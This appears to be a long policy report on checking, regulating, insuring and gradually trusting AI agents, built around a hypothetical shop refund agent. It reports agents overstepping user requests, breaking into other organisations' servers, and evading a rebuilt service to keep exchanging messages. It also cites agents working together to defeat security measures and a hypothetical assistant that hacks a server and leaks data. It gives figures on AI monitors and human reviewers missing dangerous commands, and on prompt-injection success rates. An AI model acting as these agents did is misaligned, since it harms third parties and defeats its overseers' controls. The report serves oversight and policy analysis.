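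In Anthropic's experiment, the human testers and the automated check tended to miss the same dangerous commands. The testers caught six of the 116 that the automated check missed, but would have caught about 16 if the two sets of misses had been unrelated. Combining both would have stopped only 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the automated check alone. The overlap is probably larger between two copies of one model.

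Designers can make a reviewing model more independent of the agent it checks by choosing what information it receives. Claude Code's automated check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to approve an action. When Anthropic added the agent's text and the tools' results, the check got worse at detecting actions that went beyond the user's request.

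Even without that text, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but treated something the user had said, such as "clean up the PR", as permission. Anthropic doesn't consider the check a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

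A reviewer also has to look at the evidence. *Counting the Bandages* describes an experiment on what appear to be AI reviewers, which could look up the figures in a draft before it went to a client. In one group, the prompt gave the error rate as 3% when it was 30%. Reviewers in this group looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When the prompt gave the true rate, every reviewer looked something up and no wrong figure reached the client. The misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused an average of 135 minutes of work later. Reviewers that looked up the relevant line corrected the figure every time, so the failures came from skipped checks rather than a lack of ability.

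A shop could therefore make the review worse by telling its reviewing model how good the refund agent is, unless it also requires the model to look up the records in every case.

AI review helps in some tests. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each on several coding agents. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time when it ran with full access, and 6% when an AI system reviewed its actions. However, these attacks were fixed in advance and not adapted to the reviewer.

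The evidence from ordinary code review is less encouraging. In a study of 3,109 pull requests, *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that developers merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI systems and 68% of those reviewed only by people. The paper attributes the gap partly to noisy AI comments that give the pull request's author little to act on. But reviewers were not randomly assigned, and people may choose to review changes they already want.

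### Companies want people back

Some companies have become warier of letting automated checks decide alone. In July and August 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat asked readers and panel members whether their organisations let agents make certain changes to live systems based only on automated evaluation, or were building towards that within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among organisations that deploy autonomous agents, the share doing either fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

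The 56% combines the 32% that already allowed such changes for specific low-risk agents or tasks in August and the 24% that were working on it. The August survey had 140 respondents, but 16% of them don't deploy autonomous agents, so the percentages describe about 118 organisations. Each month's respondents were a different, self-selected group, so the difference between surveys doesn't necessarily mean that companies changed their minds. August's group also included more people with the final say over AI purchases, though the share fell among them too, from 88% to 61%.

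VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (July 2026) covers 157 enterprises and puts the share at about two-thirds. If this figure includes organisations without autonomous agents, the comparable August figure is 47%, and the fall is about as large. If it comes from an earlier survey, July's 75% may have been a brief peak.

Plumb stresses that the surveys don't establish why respondents became more cautious, but respondents did have reasons for caution. Of those whose organisations test AI before release, 61% said that at least one agent or other AI feature had passed those tests and then failed customers within the past year. A company with one such failure counts the same as a company with 50, so the 61% isn't a failure rate.

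When VentureBeat asked which reliability investment would grow most, human review was the most common answer, at 30%. Companies that expand it without measuring how many errors reviewers catch could add a step that stops few of them.

### What more reviewers would not solve

Much of the shortage of review comes from how organizations are run. The company that He and colleagues studied set a target for output but none for review, and its official measure of success didn't reflect that people were reading less of the code. It could have set both targets, as He and colleagues recommend, and decided in advance which changes may skip human review. A shop faces no technical barrier to planting false claims among its refunds or giving its AI reviewer access to the ledger; it only needs someone with the authority and budget to do so.

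Even a company with plenty of reviewers and ideal incentives would face two technical barriers. No known method reliably keeps people alert through thousands of requests that are nearly all harmless, and most of the evidence for the proposed remedies comes from other kinds of work. Nor can a company guarantee, by any known method, that a reviewing model doesn't share the agent's blind spots. It can test the model on known errors, but such a test is least likely to include the errors that both systems miss.

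Better agents make the first of these barriers worse. If the refund agent errs in 3% of cases, an employee who checks 32 refunds a day sees about one bad one every day. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the same employee sees one about every 31 working days and has to recognise it after approving about a thousand good ones.

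## Standards, outside assessors and regulation

An electric kettle shows how established certification works. A laboratory certifies the kettle for one use, heating water in a home, against a published standard that lists the tests and the required results. An accreditation body checks that the laboratory is competent. If the kettle proves dangerous, US law requires the companies that make and sell it to tell a safety regulator.

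In December 2026, the agent that handles refunds for that kettle has few of these things:

| Part of certification | Kettle | Refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defined use | Heating water in a home | The shop's own policy |
| Required evidence | Listed tests with pass marks | No agreed test or pass mark |
| Accredited assessor | A laboratory that an accreditation body checks | Auditors without official credentials; California plans to designate some |
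| Incident reporting | A legal duty to report dangerous defects | Mostly voluntary |

One certificate can also cover every kettle of the same design for years, but a certificate for the refund agent would lapse whenever the agent's model, tools or permissions changed.

NIST has begun work on the missing tests. In July 2026 it launched a programme that, ExecutiveGov reports, evaluates models on data withheld from developers, so they can't train on it. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, notes that the programme grades models in selected areas. The grades could help a shop choose a model, but they wouldn't cover the shop's own tools and refund policy.

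### The US practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents with agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* counts significant uninstructed actions as a control incident if they compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits concerning the task or human oversight. It defines a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

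The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server, but a control incident can also involve no hacking, as when an agent makes an unauthorised payment.

The refund agent could produce several kinds of event:

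| Event | Likely category |
| --- | --- |
| The agent skips the identity check unprompted and pays a stranger | Control incident, if significant |
| It tries to do so, but the permission layer refuses | Near-miss |
| It pays a stranger because of instructions hidden in a message | Attack |
| It refunds a working kettle because the customer lied | Neither, because the agent kept to its limits |

*The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, gives a reason for leaving out actions that an attacker directed: different causes may require different investigations. After a prompt injection, the shop has to find the planted text, whereas after an uninstructed action it has to examine the model, the task and the controls.

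But the shop will often see only that money went to a stranger, and it can't classify the event until it knows why. A count of control incidents also leaves out everything that thieves make the agent do, which could be most of a refund agent's serious failures. Anyone measuring how often agents exceed their authority needs to count both control incidents and the failures that thieves cause.

The practices fall into five stages, which National Law Review summarises in detail:

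- **Prepare:** limit the agent's access, run drills, and design controls on the assumption that agents will often find the flaws in them.
- **Detect:** use monitors that the agent can't interfere with, and set decoys that reveal when it has left its permitted area.
- **Respond:** preserve the evidence, including tool calls that the controls refused, then shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents.
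- **Recover:** verify containment before any agent resumes work.
- **Report:** tell the affected parties, meet legal duties, and voluntarily share control incidents and near-misses with the government.

The recovery stage requires the most verification. The operator rebuilds the system from versions it has verified and repairs the flaws that the agent exploited. It then confirms that the monitors, logs, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits work. It should also verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's run. If the incident happened during training, the repair must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect.

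OpenAI's experience in July supports this advice. It rebuilt the service its agents had misused, but the agents soon found another way to exchange messages. A replay alone might not have prevented that, because it tests only the route an agent has already taken. Suppose the refund agent pays customers whenever the code service fails to respond. The shop can disconnect the service, repeat the cases and confirm that the permission layer now blocks the refunds. It still has to test slow, garbled and duplicate responses.

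The practices also advise operators to start or resume work only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. This makes those leaders responsible for the decision but doesn't specify how much evidence they need. One company's leaders might accept a single successful replay and another's might want 30,000 clean cases, and both would be following the advice. The agencies list severity scores for incidents as future work.

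All ten practices are voluntary, but National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. It also predicts that the new definitions will appear in contracts.

### Deployers and victims

A refund shop is at the edge of the intended audience. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they "may also apply to deployers". According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA was thinking particularly of agents that are not yet on the market and run with reduced safeguards.

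On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced guidance for organisations that adopt agents, jointly with the NSA and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. This guidance came before the document that National Law Review calls the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agents. The CISA guidance is also closer to what the shop needs.

Writing in TechRadar in December, the Mitiga executive criticises the October practices for leaving victims exposed, because they address the companies that run agents, not the third parties agents harm. He has a point about the audience, but the practices do call for operators to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target, and to open a channel for outsiders to report incidents.

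Both measures depend on the operator. Neither of the affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the break-ins, and OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia's government about the Medicare access. Such victims need their own way to recognise an agent in their systems and find out who runs it, which advice to operators can't provide.

Eurasia Review raises a related problem, the lack of a common international record of control failures and near-misses. It proposes a standard report of the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the operator contained it, and the effects. For the refund agent, the first two entries might be "settle a claim for a $50 kettle" and "paid before the identity check". If a thousand shops reported failures this way, a supplier could see whether their agents had the same fault.

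MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a two-part update of its main incident-response guide. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and the other would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST also plans guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents and may revise its advice on keeping logs.

### What the law requires

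The EU AI Act comes closest to the kettle model because it regulates AI by intended use. Its list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and grading students. A company that develops a system for a listed use must first set thresholds suited to that use, then test the system against them.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation deploying the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also requires evidence about the system's particular use.

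The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. The European Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards that companies would follow weren't ready.

The EU AI Act will provide less assurance than a product safety certificate does for a kettle. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, developers assess their own systems without an outside assessor. Article 14 requires human oversight but sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. Overseers can miss errors even when they have the power to intervene. Most of Anthropic's testers, for example, approved a dangerous command that they could have refused.

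An ordinary refund agent would probably not be high-risk. If the shop adapted the same agent to screen job applicants, the Act would apply, and under Article 25 the shop could take on the developer's duties as well as its own.

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two bills on AI auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813. From 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who offers or conducts a "covered AI audit" to be registered with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organisations", which must demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks.

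Neither law requires anyone to commission an audit. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) bars reading the law as requiring anyone who "develops, deploys, or operates" AI to undergo one. Both developers and deployers can choose to hire a verifier.

The bill was originally much closer to certification, as the earlier drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. In the first version, the state's attorney general would have authorised private bodies to certify AI models and applications, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care. A later draft had a commission write standards for assessing AI systems. Under the final law, prospective verifiers propose their own benchmarks and methods and a state agency decides whether the verifiers qualify, so California has rules for assessors but no standard that an agent has to meet.

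It may add one. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to recent cases of agents working together to defeat security measures. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the order brings forward the publication of criteria for verifiers to 1 May 2027 and key work on the auditor registry to 1 December 2027. It also asked experts to consider whether the law should require developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to have:

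- verifiers on site;
- outside checks of their safety filings;
- an independently tested "kill switch".

Their recommendations were due on 16 November. Two days later the governor's office issued a press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), announcing "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight", but the announcement itself creates no obligations.

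Other new California laws apply directly to organisations that use AI. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots.

AB 1609 is the law most relevant to the refund agent. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026), it applies from January 2027 to businesses with annual revenue above $500 million. If customers could mistake a customer-service chatbot for a person, the business must tell them that it is AI. It must also offer human help and try in good faith to connect them to a person within 15 minutes. Neither requirement concerns the accuracy of the agent's decisions, so an agent could meet both and still refuse every honest claim.

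From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of frontier models to undergo annual audits. It does not require a shop that uses one of those models to test its own agent.

On 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable. Mondaq describes the federal approach behind the September meeting as favouring self-regulation over government oversight.

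| Measure | Whom it covers | Evidence about a particular use? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October practices | Mainly developers and evaluators; voluntary | Checks before restarting, but no pass mark |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Developers and deployers | Yes, for listed uses, from December 2027 |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors | Only if a company commissions an audit that covers it |
| SB 1119 | Operators of companion chatbots | Yes, on child safety |
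| AB 1609 | Large businesses with customer-service chatbots | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | No, the audits concern the developer |
| White House accord | Six signatories; voluntary | No |

None of these measures obliges an ordinary shop to find out how often its agent pays the wrong person.

### Who checks the auditors

An outside assessor needs access to the system, independence from the company that built it, and enough time. These needs can conflict.

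In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to doing this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that month to do the same. Embedded evaluators could study a model during training and before release. METR has said that outsiders need such access to tell whether a model has improved or merely hides its misbehaviour.

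The promises of access are voluntary, so a company could withdraw access after an unwelcome finding. Working inside the company also makes independence harder. One criterion in SB 813 is whether a verifier is free of "operational or management dependence" on the party it assesses, and an evaluator who uses the developer's offices, computers and data depends on it considerably. A law that guaranteed access would help, because the developer could no longer use access as leverage.

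Assessors can also depend on the companies they assess for payment. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argues in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the public can't expect industry "to simply grade its own homework". Under SB 813, the company being assessed may still pay the verifier, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

Forbidding auditors' fees from depending on the result prevents the crudest form of bribery, but a company can still choose a lenient auditor. Suppose two auditors charge the same fee, but given the same 100 agents, one would fail 30 and the other 5. A supplier with a doubtful agent will hire the second, and over time the stricter auditor loses business. The state could prevent this by assigning auditors to companies or by repeating a random sample of audits itself.

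California gives its agency some power over auditors. SB 813 requires the agency to write procedures for suspending verifiers, taking into account conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and poor records. AB 1405 lets people report misconduct. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* adds that auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work and must describe each audit's limitations in their report.

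These rules concern an auditor's honesty and qualifications more than its ability to find faults. The agency could measure that ability by planting errors. For example, it could give each applicant 20 refund agents, ten of which sometimes skip the identity check, and count how many of those ten the applicant identifies. SB 813's minimum criteria don't include such a test, but the agency can add one.

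Strict independence rules also shrink the pool of auditors. Mondaq reports that an auditor may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past 12 months. This is sensible, but it can exclude the people who best understand an AI company's systems, because they have often left the company recently.

Assessing every deployment separately could require a great deal of work. Suppose 1,000 shops each use a different configuration, and an audit takes a team two weeks. With 50 working weeks in a year, annual audits would occupy 40 teams. If the shops' suppliers update their models every month and each update requires a full audit, the number of teams would rise to 480.

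Assessors could avoid much of this work by examining the shared parts once, such as the model and the payment software, and then checking only what each shop has changed. Similarly, SB 813 directs the agency to let earlier audits count where they satisfy substantially similar requirements. But this approach could miss faults that arise only when two parts that passed separately are combined.

### The case against early standards

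Some people oppose mandatory standards because nobody yet knows what a good test of an agent looks like, and a law could entrench a poor one. OpenAI found faulty tests in the widely used benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which supports this view. If a regulator had required a pass mark on that benchmark, companies would have had to keep training models to satisfy those tests.

A poor standard could also be worse than none if it gave buyers false confidence. A shop that sees a certificate may stop checking a sample of its own refunds, even though the certificate covers only some of the ways the agent can fail.

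The objection is much stronger against requiring a particular test than against requiring a particular result. Any fixed set of 500 refund cases will become outdated, and suppliers will train on it if they can. But a rule that the agent must check identity before making any payment can stay the same whichever model the agent uses. A regulator could set that rule, state how much evidence it wants, and let assessors change their test cases as often as they like. California's law also requires the agency to review its criteria regularly.

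If assessors choose which test to use, a company can look for the easiest one. Businesses also dislike vague rules. Mondaq quotes the business group CalChamber's complaint about "overly broad definitions or undefined standards" in SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. The governor signed that law on 30 September.

Standards could also favour large firms, because an audit costs about the same however many customers a supplier has. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 takes 30,000 cases with no failures, which would cost $180,000 to check by hand. A supplier that sells one standard refund agent to 1,000 shops could recover this by charging each shop $180, while a supplier with ten shops would have to charge each one $18,000.

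Lawmakers can reduce this advantage by requiring less evidence for agents that can do less harm. An agent that can spend at most $500 a day needs less proof than one that can spend $60,000. AB 1609's revenue threshold exempts small businesses entirely, but a theft victim loses just as much when the business involved is small. Public test cases and shared tools would reduce small suppliers' costs without weakening the standard.

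Large firms can also gain when there is no standard. If buyers have no way to compare agents, they may choose the best-known supplier, and a small company with a more reliable product can't prove that it is better.

### What a willing regulator still could not write

The missing parts of certification for the refund agent are mostly institutional, and they require legal authority, money and people rather than new science. The agent's use is narrow, a program can check its most important rules against the logs, and a sample of 500 claims can show that its error rate is below 0.6%. A regulator could require all of this now. An accreditation body could test auditors with planted faults, and a reporting scheme could collect the number of refunds along with the number of failures.

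A standard for a general office assistant would also face technical barriers. The assistant's uses have no clear boundary, so the regulator couldn't list the cases it must handle. Even an assessor with full access would have no dependable way to show that the assistant behaves the same when it doesn't suspect a test, or that it causes a catastrophe less than once in a million tasks. If a law required such proof today, an assessor couldn't honestly certify the assistant.

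The regulator could still certify a narrower product. For example, it could approve the assistant for drafting e-mails for an employee to send, but not for moving money.

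## Liability and insurance

A shop may check its refund agent even where no regulator requires it to, because it would have to pay for the agent's mistakes or because its insurer insists. Both reasons are weaker if nobody can tell in advance who would pay.

### Two mistakes and who answers for them

An agent owns nothing and can't appear in court, so any compensation has to come from a person or company behind it. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a guide to US law from the law firm Dickinson Wright, lists four such parties: the developer that trained the model, the supplier that packaged it as an agent, the business that deployed it, and the employee who started it. The customer who writes to the refund agent may also be at fault.

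Suppose a shop's AI agent refunds $150 for a $50 kettle. The shop loses $100 and can ask the customer to return the money. Whether it can recover anything from the supplier or the model developer depends largely on its contracts. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The shop probably can't avoid responsibility by blaming the agent, because nearly every US state has a law under which an automated program can bind a business to a contract that no employee has seen. If the agent had only promised the $150, the customer might have been able to insist on it.

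Suppose the agent sends a customer's address and order history to a stranger, who uses them in a fraud that costs her $500. She would probably seek compensation from the shop first, because she bought from it and it gave the agent access to her data. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* expects US courts to ask what the shop authorised through its instructions and settings, and what an outsider could reasonably believe the agent was allowed to do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an Indian court is likely to treat an agent as its deployer's instrument, which would also make the shop responsible.

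A claim against the supplier or the model developer is harder. Tort law, which covers compensation for harm, can usually assign responsibility if the user controls what a system does or the developer can foresee the harm. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that agents weaken both conditions. The refund agent is a fairly easy case, because anyone who sells an agent that handles customer records can foresee a leak. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* describes a harder case from a working group convened by Singapore's media regulator. An AI personal assistant has to book a class while its user sleeps. It finds that the server holding her data is down and, without being told to, hacks into it and leaks other people's data.

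### What courts have decided

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is an early decision about a chatbot's statements. Jake Moffatt booked flights after a grandmother's death because the airline's chatbot had said that passengers could claim a reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

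Records mattered even in this small dispute. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never submitted. It also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure.

*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries, rejecting the defence that users can check for themselves. Two US rulings matter more for suppliers, although neither decided that the company was liable. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a court let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead. In *Mobley v. Workday*, another court let a job applicant argue that the vendor of an AI screening tool was liable as the employer's agent.

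Many hacking laws require intent, which makes them hard to apply when an AI agent breaks into a computer, because the company may not have known what its agent was doing. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, and in October 2026 two US senators announced a bill that would create civil and criminal liability for companies whose agents hack. The legal scholars Gervais and Nay think existing law can adapt. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* reports their argument that courts already attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds, and could treat an agent's conduct similarly without making the agent a legal person.

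### The EU's product liability directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Its definition of a product includes software, so a commercially supplied agent almost certainly qualifies, and the agent's model is probably a component. If a defect in the model made the agent defective, the victim could claim the full amount from either the supplier or the model developer. Neither can use a contract, including a "solely responsible" clause, to limit its liability to the victim. A shop that substantially modifies the agent outside the supplier's control can also become liable as a manufacturer.

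Yet the directive probably covers neither of the refund agent's two mistakes. It compensates only natural persons, and only for death or injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. The shop is a company, and its $100 loss is financial. The leak cost the customer $500 but left her data intact, so she would have a claim under the directive only if the leak also caused a harm it covers, such as a medically recognised psychological injury. Otherwise she would have to rely on data protection law or national rules on contracts and negligence, which the directive leaves in place. The directive would much more clearly cover a family whose photos an agent had deleted.

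### How uncertainty affects deployment

If companies don't know which of them will be liable for a harm, they may all fail to prevent it. Suppose leaks cost outsiders an average of $5 per request, and either the agent's supplier or the shop using it could prevent them for $3. If each thinks there is a 50% chance that a court would make the other pay, each expects to lose $2.50 by doing nothing, so neither spends the $3 that would prevent $5 of harm.

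A rule that clearly assigned the loss to either party would help. Even if the shop had to cover the whole loss, it could pay the supplier $3 to fix the fault, provided it could verify the repair.

Uncertainty about liability can also delay useful deployments. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of concerns about errors. This is indirect evidence, since a leader may worry about errors without thinking of lawsuits. Trout also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents.

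### What an insurer needs to know

To set a premium, an insurer multiplies the number of losses it expects by the average cost of each, then adds a margin for expenses and bad years. For an agent, the number of losses is the hardest part to estimate. Even after 30,000 cases without a leak, the refund agent might leak data once in 10,000 requests. The shop receives 365,000 requests a year, so the insurer couldn't rule out about 36 leaks a year, which would cost $18,000 at $500 each. The true number might be zero, but the insurer would charge a higher premium because of the uncertainty.

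In most kinds of insurance, insurers gradually settle such questions using past claims. Trout and colleagues argue that agents change too fast for that and propose supplementing the claims history with test results. Better verification could then directly lower a shop's premium.

How large the margin must be depends on whether losses happen separately or together. Suppose 1,000 shops each have a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 loss. On average, they claim $1 million a year. If their losses are independent, the insurer gets about ten claims in a typical year, and the number exceeds 20 less than once in 500 years, so $2 million is nearly always enough.

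But suppose all the shops use one model, and a loss happens only when a faulty update makes every agent fail. In 99 years out of 100 there are no claims, and in the remaining year there are 1,000, totaling $100 million. The average is still $1 million a year, but an insurer with $2 million could pay only 2% of what it owed. Signing up more shops that use the same model would only increase the amount owed in the bad year.

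Real losses fall somewhere between these extremes. Three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, but a company with a good permission layer might escape a fault that harms another customer of the same provider. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company. He was more worried about one model's failure causing thousands of claims at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 26 insurance products and exclusions and found none that covers this risk.

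Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses from a model provider's failure. To apply that exclusion, an insurer would have to establish whether the model or the insured shop's settings caused a leak, and Trout and colleagues note that insurers can't enforce it without suitable logs.

### What policies cover at present

Most policies that might cover an agent's mistakes don't mention AI. Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in this "silent" category, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Whether the insurer pays then depends on wording written without agents in mind.

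*When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, gives the example of how a policy counts events. The refund agent might cause 1,000 leaks that cost the shop $500 each, under a policy that makes the shop pay the first $10,000 of each event. The insurer would pay $490,000 if the policy treats the leaks as one event, but nothing if it treats them as 1,000 events.

Some insurers are removing the ambiguity by excluding AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies, which cover claims by outsiders. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces Verisk's definition of generative AI, which includes any model that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". The refund agent fits that definition. The exclusions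 apply to bodily injury, property damage, and a category that includes some privacy claims, so they could remove cover for the leak. They wouldn't affect the $150 refund, which is none of these.

Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that the insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion for policies on professional errors and directors' liability. In July, neither Verisk nor a lawyer the journal interviewed knew how many insurers would adopt the new exclusions. Hindustan Times reports that AIG and Chubb can use Verisk's forms, and that Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objected in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step", though it has reason to resist because brokers act for the companies that buy insurance.

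Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI:

| Seller | Maximum cover | What it checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Armilla | $25 million | Tests the model and reviews the client's risk management |
| AIUC | $50 million | Requires an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1 |
| Munich Re | $50 million | Not stated in the reports on its limit |

The first two limits and AIUC's audit come from Leung and colleagues. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) describes Armilla's tests and reports that the company declines to cover medical diagnostics.

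Leung and colleagues also compared 55 AI threats with the 26 products and exclusions. Of the combinations for which they found a public position, 53% were covered, 28% were unclear and 20% were excluded. They relied heavily on marketing material and warn that checking the actual policies would show less coverage.

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers have better incentives than ordinary auditors, because an insurer that approves a bad agent has to pay for the agent's mistakes. This is a good answer to the problem of companies choosing lenient auditors. But an insurer loses only what victims successfully claim. If customers never trace their leaks to the shop, the insurer has little reason to demand a check that would prevent them.

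### Can liability replace mandatory checks?

Liability gives a shop enough reason to check its agent only if victims can trace the harm to the shop and the shop has enough money to pay them. Harm from leaked data is difficult to trace.

Suppose a shop with $200,000 in assets has a 1% chance each year of a leak that would cost its customers $2 million. The expected harm is $20,000 a year, but the shop can lose only $200,000, so its own expected loss is $2,000. It would turn down a $5,000 safeguard that removed the risk. Compulsory insurance could correct this if the premium reflected the full harm and fell when the shop bought the safeguard. Insurance coverage is much too small for the largest AI developers. Specialist insurers put these developers' potential liabilities at tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, though the insurers have an interest in high estimates.

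Liability also requires records. Under the EU directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence it has. If the company never kept a log, it has none to disclose, so this presumption may not help the victim. The court can still help if technical difficulty makes her case excessively hard to prove, but she has to show that a defect, or its link to her loss, is likely. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a legal standard for agents that includes logs detailed enough to reconstruct what happened.

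Defenders of liability can reply that it lets each firm choose the cheapest adequate check. A law requiring an employee to check every refund would cost the shop $6,000 a day. If a permission layer and a daily sample of 20 cases prevented nearly as much harm for $200 a day, a shop facing full liability would choose them, and its insurer could lower its premium. A regulator would struggle to find the best combination for every shop.

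This is a good argument against prescribing one particular check, but it doesn't show that firms will keep the records or hold the money that liability depends on. The historical example Trout and colleagues give suggests that legislation is also needed. They credit better technology and safety practices, with help from insurers' inspectors, for halving US workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945. But this followed laws that clarified employers' liability and made workers' compensation insurance compulsory. Catalini and colleagues likewise want stronger liability alongside public investment in verification.

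For ordinary refunds, a law could require reliable logs and proof that the shop can pay, and let the shop and its insurer choose the checks. Some verification would still be mandatory, because someone has to confirm that the logs are complete.

### Which obstacles are technical

Most obstacles to liability and insurance for the refund agent are institutional. Legislators could decide who pays for a leak and require records, suppliers could accept responsibility for their own faults, and insurers could state clearly whether they cover agents.

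Correlated failure is the technical barrier to insuring AI agents. Insurers have no known way to estimate how often a model update will cause the same serious fault in thousands of businesses. Even with a complete log, investigators may not be able to determine whether the model or a business's settings caused a failure, because the agent may behave differently when they repeat the case.

An insurer can work around this when something other than the model limits the loss. If the refund shop's permission layer works, the agent can pay out at most $60,000 a day, so the same fault in 1,000 such shops could cost at most $60 million a day in wrongful refunds. The insurer can plan for that amount without knowing how often the model fails.

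## Widening an agent's authority in stages

A shop that can't yet show that its refund agent is safe can give the agent a little authority, collect evidence, and give it more if the evidence is good. This avoids both granting full authority anyway and confining the agent indefinitely. Each stage needs a list of permitted tasks, limits on the agent, the evidence required to leave the stage, and the events that force a return to an earlier one. A plan to stop reviewing refunds on 1 March, whatever the reviews find, doesn't meet these requirements because it depends on a date instead of evidence.

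Suppose the shop joins a chain that receives 10,000 refund requests a day. It might plan three stages, counting any payment to the wrong person as a serious error:

| | Stage one | Stage two | Stage three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | Propose refunds | Pay undisputed claims | Pay disputed claims too |
| Limits | 1,000 refunds a day, $200 each | 10,000 a day, $200 each | 10,000 a day, $500 each |
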